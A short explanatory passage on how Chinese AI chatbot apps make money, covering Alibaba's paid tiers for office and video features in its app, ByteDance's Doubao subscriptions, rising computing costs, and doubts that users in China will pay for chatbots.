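Alibaba started charging for some of the app's features in August, describing the charges as paid subscriptions for "productivity and professional features" (Alibaba 2026). The office assistant had three membership levels, and there were separate charges for making videos, with a free allowance, according to DoNews' *千问App*. ByteDance had begun selling Doubao subscriptions in May. Zhu connected such plans to the cost of computing, which had risen sharply as more people used the apps.

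Subscriptions may be difficult to sell in China. KrASIA cited a Reuters report that quoted Tencent's managers as saying the American model of charging users for chatbots is hard to copy there. Several good chatbots are free, so a company that charged for ordinary questions would probably lose users to its rivals. Charging for long office tasks and video makes more sense, because they use a lot of computing and can save people time at work.

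The people who pay for these features may not be the ones who came for the vouchers. An office worker who needs a report by morning might well buy a membership, but someone who orders a milk tea once a month has no reason to, so Alibaba still has to make money from her orders.
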